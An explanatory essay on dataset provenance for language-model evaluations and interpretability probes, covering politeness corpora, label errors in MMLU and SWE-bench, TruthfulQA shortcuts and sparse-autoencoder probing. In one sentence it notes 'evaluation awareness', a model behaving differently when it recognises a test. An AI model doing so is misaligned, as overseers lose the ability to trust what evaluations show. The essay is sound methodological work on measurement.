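# Choosing and documenting data for model evaluations and interpretability experiments: existing, adapted and newly built datasets

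## What provenance means, and three ways to obtain data

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A behavioural evaluation gives a language model a set of inputs and scores its responses. In an interpretability experiment, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text, and try to work out what they represent. Both methods need data, such as sentences, questions or conversations, usually labelled with the right answers. A finding applies primarily to the data used to obtain it, so its meaning depends on where those data came from.

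Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents politeness, that is, whether something in its activations differs reliably between polite and impolite text. She needs examples of both. She can use an existing labelled corpus, edit one to suit her experiment, or have a language model write new sentences.

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) provides a labelled corpus of almost 11,000 requests that users had posted to one another on Wikipedia and on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request has exactly two sentences, the second a question. Five crowd workers living in the United States rated each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite" while imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. The researchers put the workers' scores on a common scale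 and averaged the five. Anyone who uses the corpus unchanged accepts all of these decisions, so "polite" means polite to crowd workers in the United States picturing an office email. The sentences also differ in topic, grammar and mood, because their writers wanted a page edited or a question cleared up and weren't trying to illustrate a concept. The corpus has been public since 2013, so the training data of a model trained on web text may include the posts, perhaps with their scores.

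*Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) took the second route, adapting an existing corpus. It kept only the top-rated and bottom-rated quarters, 2,739 posts each, and labelled them "polite" and "rude". Among the Wikipedia requests, all five workers fell on the same side of the polite/impolite line for 62% of the bottom quarter and 51% of the top quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two quarters in between. Dropping the middle half therefore removes most of the doubtful labels, but success at telling very polite requests from very impolite ones is weak evidence of how well a model handles the ordinary requests that were dropped. The label "rude" is also stronger than the original rating, because a request can be rated at the low end of a slider without being rude. The model may still have seen the remaining posts in training.

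If the researcher instead asks a language model for several hundred polite requests and as many blunt ones, the labels come from her instructions rather than from a reader's judgment. She can also try to control what varies between the two sets, but she may not succeed. Northeastern University's *Week 3*, a course page on evaluation methods, presents "Could you please pass the salt?" and "Pass the salt." as a pair that differs in politeness but not in length, yet the first has six words and the second has three. The sentences are probably new to the model under study. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend checking whether models have already seen the test items, even when another model wrote them.

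### The terms

A dataset's *provenance* is its documented origin and every change made to it since. A provenance record for the 2020 version of the politeness data would look roughly like this.

| Part of provenance | The adapted politeness data |
|---|---|
| Source | Wikipedia talk pages and Stack Exchange comments |
| Author or generator | Users of the two sites, writing to one another |
| Purpose | For the writers, to get help or an edit; for the first researchers, to test theories of politeness and social power |
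| Labelling | Five US crowd workers per request, slider ratings, averaged |
| Edits | Middle half removed; scores replaced by "polite" and "rude" |
| Version | 10,956 posts in the 2020 study; 10,957 by the original counts |

In the last row, the 2013 counts (4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange) add up to one more than the later study reports. One post cannot affect any result, but a reader cannot tell from the two papers whether somebody removed a duplicate, issued a corrected file or miscounted, and an undocumented change of a thousand labels would be just as hard to trace. Garasto, in *Creating and Evaluating datasets in AI*, would also record the licence of each source and the uses for which the makers think the data unsuitable. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, gives the underlying reason for keeping such a record,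 which is that another group collecting similar information with other tools would end up with a quite different dataset.

Here, an *existing dataset* is one that other people made before the experiment and that the researcher uses unchanged. An *adapted dataset* is one that somebody has relabelled, filtered, reformatted or edited for a new purpose. For example, the 2013 corpus becomes an adapted dataset if the researcher removes its middle half. A *constructed dataset* is one that people, templates or a model produce for the experiment. *Synthetic data* are items that a language model wrote, and they can make up all or part of an adapted or constructed dataset.

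Social scientists call politeness a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly, as height can. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers. Two traditional checks are whether a test agrees with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether it can be distinguished from tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). A measure of politeness should agree with other measures of politeness and be distinguishable from measures of formality.

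The problem is often a *surface cue*, a feature such as length or a particular word that goes with the label in one dataset but is not the property itself. "Please" is a likely example here. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that requests with "please" in the middle scored 0.49 on a scale where the average request scores 0, while requests that opened with "please", such as "Please do not remove warnings", scored −0.30. A detector that only looked for the word would classify all the salt sentences correctly but misclassify some Wikipedia requests. The usual defence is the *minimal pair*, two items that differ only in the property under study. "Could you check the date?" and "Can't you check the date?" are closer to a minimal pair than the salt sentences are, since both are five-word questions that ask for the same thing.

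A *label error* is an item whose recorded correct answer is wrong or ambiguous. When the five workers split three to two on a request, it would become a label error if the researcher recorded it as "polite" and scored a model against that label. But as Garasto points out, disagreement among labellers may come from carelessness or from real uncertainty about the right label, and a researcher who deletes every disputed item treats all disagreement as noise.

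*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on the Stack Exchange posts together with their politeness scores could reproduce a score from memory without assessing the post.

### What the data do in each kind of study

In a behavioural evaluation, the data are the test. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the recorded one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A politeness evaluation could ask a model to rate 500 requests and compare its ratings with the crowd workers'. Each mislabelled request would shift the result by at most one part in 500.

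In an interpretability experiment the data can do a good deal more than that, and their faults can spread further. They may train the instrument itself. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property, and the common form is linear. As *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets it out, the probe takes the activations *H* at layer *k* and computes

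softmax(*W H*ₖ + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a set of constants, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities, here for "polite" and "impolite". Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, and the language model itself stays frozen. Everything that *W* and *b* pick up about politeness therefore comes from the labelled examples. If the polite examples are also the longer ones, the probe can learn length, and it will still score well on further examples from the same dataset, because they have the same fault.

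The choice of data also determines which activations a researcher studies. In steering, a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, researchers can find those numbers by taking the average activations on polite sentences and subtracting the average on blunt ones. The result captures any other average difference between the two sets along with politeness. Northeastern University recommends 50 to 100 contrastive pairs for this, against 2,000 to 5,000 examples for training a probe, so a writer's bad habit in a few dozen sentences can strongly affect the result. The search for a *circuit*, a set of model components claimed to carry out a particular task, also depends on the chosen inputs. If switching off five components stopped a model from adding "please" to its requests, a researcher might call those five a politeness circuit even though her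 sentences tested only that one word.

Labels can even determine which concepts an explanation uses. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) examined methods that explain an image classifier's decisions using concepts labelled in a separate set of images. Such methods cannot name a concept that nobody labelled, and their explanations can change with the image set. In explanations of why a network had recognised a corn field, "dog" was important when the images came from the Pascal dataset but not when they came from ADE20k. The paper also observed that the choice of dataset had depended almost entirely on which ones came with concept labels. By contrast, *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) trained a network on raw text and grouped its activations into clusters, which led to two politeness strategies that the paper described as new, indefinite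 pronouns and punctuation.

Activations depend on the text that the model is processing, so it matters who wrote that text. *On-policy data* are responses that the studied model produced itself, such as a refusal whose activations the researcher records as the model writes it. *Off-policy data* are responses from another source that the researcher feeds to the model, such as a refusal written by a different chatbot. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, reports that the training data for probes that monitor deployed models are almost always synthetic. In his experiments, four language models wrote the training conversations and the probes read the activations of other models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3, so the data were off-policy. He then tested the probes on fourteen further sets, many of them drawn from existing collections.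 The labels for these sets came largely from language models, and he checked only some of them by hand. To interpret the accuracy figures from such a study, a reader needs to know where the training conversations, the test sets and the labels each came from.

For a long time, researchers paid little attention to how much any of this changes the conclusions. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that researchers had not thoroughly studied the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition.

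### The rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb is to use an existing dataset if one fits, adapt one if none fits exactly, and build a new one only as a last resort. This is partly because collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, and partly because results on the same data are easier to compare.

Similar rules have been published in neighbouring fields. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning datasets, advise looking for data to reuse, repurpose or recycle (ordered from least to most altered) before collecting any from scratch, because this saves resources. Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, come closer to the full rule. They surveyed 423 datasets for neuromorphic sensors, mostly cameras that register changes at individual pixels instead of taking whole frames, and found researchers making new datasets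 where old ones might have worked, often to suit a particular algorithm. They want researchers to use existing data whenever possible, to amend or extend a dataset that falls short, and to explain in print why existing datasets are inadequate before making another. They also argue that a person who defines both the data and the task can bias the result. The politeness researcher runs this risk when she writes her own sentences to test her own hypothesis.

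For language models, Bean and colleagues recommend the reverse. They would have the makers of benchmarks prefer newly constructed datasets, because reuse leaves them little control over construct validity and makes it likelier that models have met the items in training. Actual practice is a mixture. Of the benchmarks in their review, 43.3% included new handcrafted items, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% had items that a language model generated, with only about a third relying on a single source. (The review took in only papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, so it cannot show how often researchers simply run an old one as it stands.)

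Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether findings hold when the data changes. The politeness corpus gives some reason to doubt that they do. A classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained on Stack Exchange requests sorted other Stack Exchange requests into polite and impolite with 78.2% accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on Wikipedia was 67.5% accurate on Stack Exchange, where people scored 80.9% and guessing would score 50%. These classifiers used words and grammar, not activations, so this doesn't prove anything about probes, but a probe trained on one site could fail in the same way. If findings usually do carry over, a researcher with one decent existing dataset doesn't need to build another.

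Supporters of the three choices also disagree about whether constructed tests measure the same thing as natural ones. Sentences written for a test let the researcher control length, topic and wording. But they may leave out most of what people do when they are being polite, and a model that can recognise the artificial setting, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently.

They also disagree about whether public data stay usable. The preference for existing datasets developed when a test could stay online for years without affecting the systems it tested. Developers now train models on text from the web, and a corpus from 2013 has had more than a decade to end up in their training data.

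## The case for using existing datasets first

The case for starting with existing data is largely that it helps other people judge the results. If the politeness researcher reports that her probe is 85% accurate on sentences she wrote herself, readers can't tell whether that's good. If she used a public corpus instead, they could look up what other methods scored on the same requests, download the data and try a method of their own. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) add in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that sharing lowers the cost of entry, since a wealthy institution can pay for collection and labelling once and everyone else can use the data. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch said that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars. A small team that avoids even a fraction of that expense has more time for the experiment.

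Labels that predate a hypothesis also can't have been influenced by it. The crowd workers who rated the politeness corpus before 2013 didn't know what researchers would later look for in a language model's activations. A researcher who writes her own polite and blunt sentences knows what she hopes to find, and may write, without noticing, the kind of polite sentence her hypothesis is about. And text that people wrote for their own reasons varies in ways she wouldn't think of. For example, Wikipedia's editors wrote many requests that open with "please" and still strike readers as less polite than average, which few people inventing test sentences would include.

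Finally, people have usually had time to find the faults in a dataset that has been public for years, while a new dataset may have worse faults that nobody has found yet. Egele and colleagues give the example of the Boston house prices dataset, which remains online so that researchers can check old results and study its social bias, though other uses are now discouraged.

### Choosing an existing evaluation

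Governments have begun to publish advice on reusing datasets well. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test AI models. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. *Best Practice* gives a fairly demanding account of what it takes to reuse existing automatically graded tests. It doesn't cover how to build new ones, so it isn't evidence that reuse is better.

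Evaluators should first decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure. They should then survey the public benchmarks, writing down what they expect each one to measure and how that relates to their purpose. For each candidate, they should read some of the items where they can, look for evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers claim, and record whether it measures the target directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome they care about. They should also check that it is neither too easy nor too hard. Some benchmarks are "saturated" for the strongest models, meaning that the top scores are too close together to distinguish between them. Evaluators should also consider the variety and number of items, the risk of contamination, the cost, and whether anyone has published results on the benchmark.

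Published results can help an evaluator check that a model is being run correctly. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed or misconfigured version of it, and an evaluator who looks only at average scores might never notice. The Network advises trying a few items first and comparing the results with scores from the developer or other evaluators, which isn't possible with a brand-new dataset.

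The Network also wants evaluators to split the items into three sets: two to five items for first experiments, around 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and an untouched 20–30% for the reported score. Adjusting prompts on the same items used for the reported score tends to inflate it, and the document counts this practice among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

### A test on 113 datasets

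The best example from interpretability is research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each number, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept, such as Italian things or living rooms. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if latents do capture those concepts, they should help with a practical task, and chose probing as the test. They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe that must choose among a few meaningful features is less likely to learn spurious patterns.

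They gathered 113 datasets, each labeled for a yes/no question about a piece of text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a message is spam, whether an athlete is a basketball player, or whether ChatGPT wrote a paragraph. One tweet in an emotion dataset reads "is noow calmmm eating polvoron .. yuumm", which an experimenter would be unlikely to invent.

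For every dataset, they ran Google's Gemma 2 model on the texts, recorded its activations at the last token (roughly, the last word or piece of a word) and trained two kinds of probe. They trained the ordinary probes on the raw activations with five standard methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

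In most of the tests, the researchers compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. The difference between the two scores is the gain from having SAE probes available. For label noise and altered test texts, where validation data would be an unreliable guide for choosing a method, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

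| Conditions | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower with them than without |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
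| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for instance by translation, on eight datasets | Logistic regression generalised better |

One latent picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences.

SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, so testing on only a handful could have given a misleading result. Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues found an advantage on only 2.2% of their datasets. (This figure presumably describes a subset of their 113 datasets, since two wins out of 113 would be 1.8% and three would be 2.7%.) The biological weapons dataset may have been one of the rare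 favourable ones, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected a problem with the earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, which had let SAE probes read every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. Once the ordinary probes also had a good way of reading every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. A researcher who tried five datasets drawn at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one SAE win at the first rate, and a better than one-in-three chance at the second. The weak baseline therefore accounted for part of the SAE probes' apparent advantage, and testing on more datasets would not have corrected that. But more datasets do show how often SAE probes win, which makes it harder to mistake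 a single win for a general advantage.

The study made fewer separate checks than the figure of 113 datasets suggests. According to its list of sources, 53 of the datasets come from two earlier interpretability papers with Gurnee as first author, and several are closely related. Three cover which borough of New York a place is in, and three cover US states. Many are also, strictly speaking, adapted datasets, since somebody had to turn a set of categories into a series of yes/no questions.

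Some of the datasets also had faults. In the one that tests whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a text, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe reading the last token could do well by detecting that difference. In the grammar dataset, a quarter of the labels differed from the result of a vote among three language models. These faults do less harm here than they might elsewhere, because both kinds of probe used the same flawed data. They would be much more serious if someone used the grammar dataset to claim that the model represents grammaticality.

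### How much researchers borrow

Researchers in machine learning were already reusing data heavily before the current language models appeared. Koch and colleagues took their records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they use. To see how strongly researchers concentrated on a few favourites, they analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and computed a Gini coefficient for each task, the same measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, dataset *i* has *x*ᵢ uses and the average is *x̄*, then

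*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

and a correction for small samples multiplies this by *n*/(*n* − 1). The result is 0 when every dataset gets equal use and 1 when one gets all of it. The median task had reached 0.60 by 2020, which is the score that four datasets would produce if researchers had used them 24, 10, 4 and 2 times. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the study estimated a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language processing than elsewhere.

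In most tasks, more than half of the papers used datasets made for a different task, even though researchers had created more datasets for most tasks than they had borrowed from others. So suitable data may often have existed and gone unused. Koch said in the interview that part of the reason was social, because reviewers take a paper more seriously if it uses a famous dataset, even when the researcher knows of one that fits her problem better. He added that the study measured how exposed the field was to distorted results and didn't show that any distortion had happened.

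No later study has repeated this measurement exactly on language-model benchmarks. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) came closest in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They scored each benchmark's influence by its citations and GitHub popularity, then divided the score among the institutions behind it. Three institutions held almost half of the total, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89. Because this measures who makes influential benchmarks rather than how often researchers use each one, it doesn't show that concentration has increased since 2020. The figure is also rough, since the paper's own robustness check starts from 0.675. They found no statistically clear trend over time. In their simulation, even a small flow of new benchmarks broke up the concentration, while making people more reluctant to reuse worn-out ones had little effect.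 This is a problem for the rule of thumb, because a field in which everybody followed it would produce very few new datasets.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports a sharp rise since 2023 in papers using MATH, MMLU and GSM8K, three well-known tests.

### Data made for another purpose

Researchers can end up using a convenient dataset for purposes far removed from its origins. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts the history of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, health data about a Native American community that machine-learning researchers have used thousands of times as a toy classification exercise. Ciston observes that people keep using even datasets they know to be harmful, sometimes only because those are the easiest to get.

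*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) shows how this can spoil a measurement. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of a common misconception, to test whether language models generate truthful answers. Their later post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, explains that they meant models to answer in their own words, so they wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help graders recognise an answer in several wordings. They also offered a multiple-choice form with one right answer and four or five wrong ones, in which the evaluator measured how probable the model found each answer and took the most probable as its choice. Other researchers then began routinely showing the model all the options at once and asking it to pick.

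That made paraphrased options easy to rule out. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it's about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), built a simple decision tree from two tricks, striking out any option that would make another option true as well and picking the odd one out. In theory, it reaches 79.6% accuracy without using the question. A language model following the steps got about two-thirds right, compared with 22% for guessing.

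A newer version of TruthfulQA, released in response, has only two options per question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) then trained a small language model to choose between the options without seeing the question, and the model was right 83% of the time. The right answers look different from the wrong ones. For example, according to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

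Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question won't necessarily use an available shortcut, so a good score doesn't prove that the model used one. But this defence works better for behavioural evaluations than for probes. Training a probe on true and false answers favours whatever separates the two groups, so a probe for "truth" may turn out to be partly a probe for sentences that begin with "No". Interpretability researchers do train probes on TruthfulQA, and a true/false version of it is among the 113 datasets.

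Turner was able to find the flaw because the dataset was public and popular, and the flaw is now widely known. But finding it took about three years, during which papers kept reporting multiple-choice scores. A stronger argument for using existing datasets is that new ones can be worse. On MMLU, which draws on human examinations, the same kind of classifier scored 39% without the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

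### Picking favourable data

Researchers who use existing datasets can still cherry-pick them. Someone who favored SAEs could have run all 113 datasets and reported only a few on which SAE probes won. The temptation to do this grows as more datasets become available. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of papers on benchmark design, found 334 papers on language and communication in its 2024 sample and 647 in the matching sample for 2026. Papers on mathematics and formal reasoning rose from 210 to 528.

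A researcher who builds her own dataset has more freedom to shape the result than one who chooses among existing datasets. She can reword sentences, drop an awkward topic or ask a language model for another batch until the effect appears, and nobody else will see the versions she abandoned. If she instead uses only the existing datasets that suit her claim, the ones she leaves out are still public, and a sceptic can run them in an afternoon or two. It's also harder to find a favourable dataset among existing ones than to write one.

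The usual remedy is to fix the list of datasets in advance and report the result on every one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends preregistration for evaluations in general, where evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they get access to the model. It also asks them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It makes sense to keep the same record for datasets.

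Kantamneni and colleagues only partly document how they chose their datasets. They say that they first collected the datasets for other purposes and discarded some, but the identification numbers run from 5 to 163 with 46 missing and unexplained. They also acknowledge using test scores to choose which SAEs to study. Neither seems likely to have produced their conclusion, because they had expected SAEs to help, and choosing SAEs by their test scores should, if anything, have favoured SAEs. A line on each missing dataset would still help readers.

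Even if she fixes the list of datasets in advance, a researcher who knows the literature may already know which ones suit her method, and can preregister exactly those. She would do better to commit to a rule, such as using every English dataset in a named collection that has at least 1,000 labelled items. But a rule like that ignores fit, and could commit her to a poorly suited dataset, such as the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA for testing truthfulness. Someone who builds her own data can also limit her later choices, by publishing her instructions and word lists before she generates anything. That would remove much of the advantage of existing data, but not all of it, because she'd still have written the instructions with her hypothesis in mind.

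## The case for adapting existing datasets

A researcher who finds a dataset that nearly suits her experiment can change the part that doesn't fit. She keeps most of what made the data worth using, such as text that people wrote for their own reasons. She can also run the same model on the old and new versions to see what her change did, which she couldn't do with a dataset built from scratch.

The table shows the four main ways to adapt a dataset, using the politeness corpus as an example.

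| Operation | Example | What it preserves | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | New raters score the same requests | The texts | The new raters may make mistakes of their own |
| Filtering | The researcher drops requests on which the raters disagreed | Each remaining text and its label | The remaining requests may be easier than the originals |
| Reformatting | Each rating becomes an answer to "Is this request polite?" | The texts and usually the labels | The new format may allow shortcuts or change what a label means |
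| Editing items | "Could you" becomes "Can't you" | Most of each text | The old label may no longer apply, and the edit may add a surface cue |

### Correcting the labels

The best-known relabelling project rechecked part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects, from virology to law. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was right and whether it matched the recorded answer, going back to the original source where they could find it.

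Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, and about a third of its recorded answers were wrong. Many of those questions were easy, which suggests that the faults were introduced when somebody converted a textbook into data. In college chemistry, some multi-line questions had lost their last option because part of the question had been recorded as option A. Gema and colleagues often couldn't trace a fault to its cause because MMLU's makers had documented so little of their procedure.

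An error rate of about 6% matters a great deal when models are good. Suppose a test has 10,000 four-option questions, 6% of them have the wrong recorded answer, and a model is right 95% of the time. It earns 8,930 marks on the 9,400 correctly labelled questions. On the 600 mislabelled ones, it gives the true answer 570 times and is marked wrong each time. If its other 30 answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 10 of them match the faulty label and earn a mark. The model's total is 8,940, or 89.4%. Of the 1,060 answers marked wrong, 590 (about 56%) are on mislabelled questions.

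In general, if *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels, the measured score is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)/3

A model with a true accuracy of 98% would score 92.2% on the same test. The gap between the two models shrinks only from 3 points to about 2.8. Label errors of this kind therefore distort a ranking only a little, but they distort an estimate of how often a good model fails much more.

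Gema and colleagues report large changes in ranking after leaving out faulty questions, but the virology scores were too close to be good evidence that one model knows more virology than another. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. The ten models they list had all scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 questions, and each got between 37 and 40 of the remaining 43 right.

When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, people tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was fair in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several models the questions from 15 older benchmarks, using either the whole benchmark or a random subset. They then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected the answer if it was mistaken, and removed the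 question if it made no sense. One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The researchers called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should be able to score 100%.

Faulty items did cause many of the models' errors. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the average model's errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning, so faulty items had caused 77% of them. The figure was 48% for GSM8K and over half for eight of the fourteen text benchmarks. In GSM8K, cleaning removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected one more, which is 9%, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. But for a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, faulty items accounted for only 10% of the errors, and the rest were real mistakes by the models.

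Cleaning also made patterns in the remaining failures easier to see, because they were no longer mixed in with errors on faulty questions. When asked which of two events happened second, three models usually named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this type to check the pattern, and each of the three models failed on over 85% of them.

Rechecking only the questions that a model failed saves a lot of work, but it can raise the model's score and never lower it. The reviewer can leave a mark alone, change it from wrong to right, or remove the question. She never sees the questions on which the model's wrong answer matched a wrong label, because the test counted those as correct. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would restore the 570 lost marks but miss the 10 undeserved ones, for a score of 95.1% instead of 95%. The bias is tiny there, but it grows if a model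 tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels. It's also unfair to rival models, since one that answered those 10 questions correctly is still marked wrong on them.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this problem by using many models. They missed a faulty question only if every model agreed with the recorded answer, so they describe their error counts as a lower bound.

### Removing faulty items

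Some items have no right answer to record, so researchers usually drop them. The history of SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, shows the benefits and limits of this approach. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes programmers wrote for them. The model is given the report and the code and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden automatic tests, which are mostly taken from the original fix.

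Some of these tests were unfair. One task was to fix a program setting that had no effect, and the tests required the fix to print a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the bug report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified version.

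Part of that rise may have come from a change in difficulty. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% of the filtered tasks, even though OpenAI had kept as many long tasks as it could. Longer tasks presumably give reviewers more to object to, so filtering for clear tasks also tends to remove long ones. To check the effect of difficulty, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty band. Scores had risen there too, most clearly among the easier tasks, which wouldn't have happened if the filter had only shifted the mix toward easier tasks.

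OpenAI acknowledged that the filter also removed some good tasks. If the 1,699 tasks were typical, GPT-4o's two scores imply that it had solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks.

Even so, many bad tasks remained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, reasoning partly that each project's maintainers had approved every fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and that 59.4% had serious faults. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, without counting any flaws in the 362 tasks that the engineers did not review. In one faulty task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation",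 but the model had no way to determine that name. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the task described only one.

OpenAI selected tasks that a model had often failed, so this audit was one-sided, like rechecking a model's wrong answers. It was much better suited to finding tests that rejected good solutions than tests that accepted poor ones. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks that its makers had drawn from the histories of software projects in much the same way.

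In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate checks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

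Scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it had solved every sound task. Some passes may have come from lenient tests and others from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, so the faults in the benchmark could raise a score as well as lower it.

OpenAI attributes the problem to the original purpose of the bug reports and tests. Programmers wrote them while working together, often over a long discussion, and a test only had to check the particular fix they had agreed on. The approval that had reassured Epoch AI was only for that purpose. Filtering can remove the worst mismatches, but the remaining tests still weren't written to evaluate models. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically for that.

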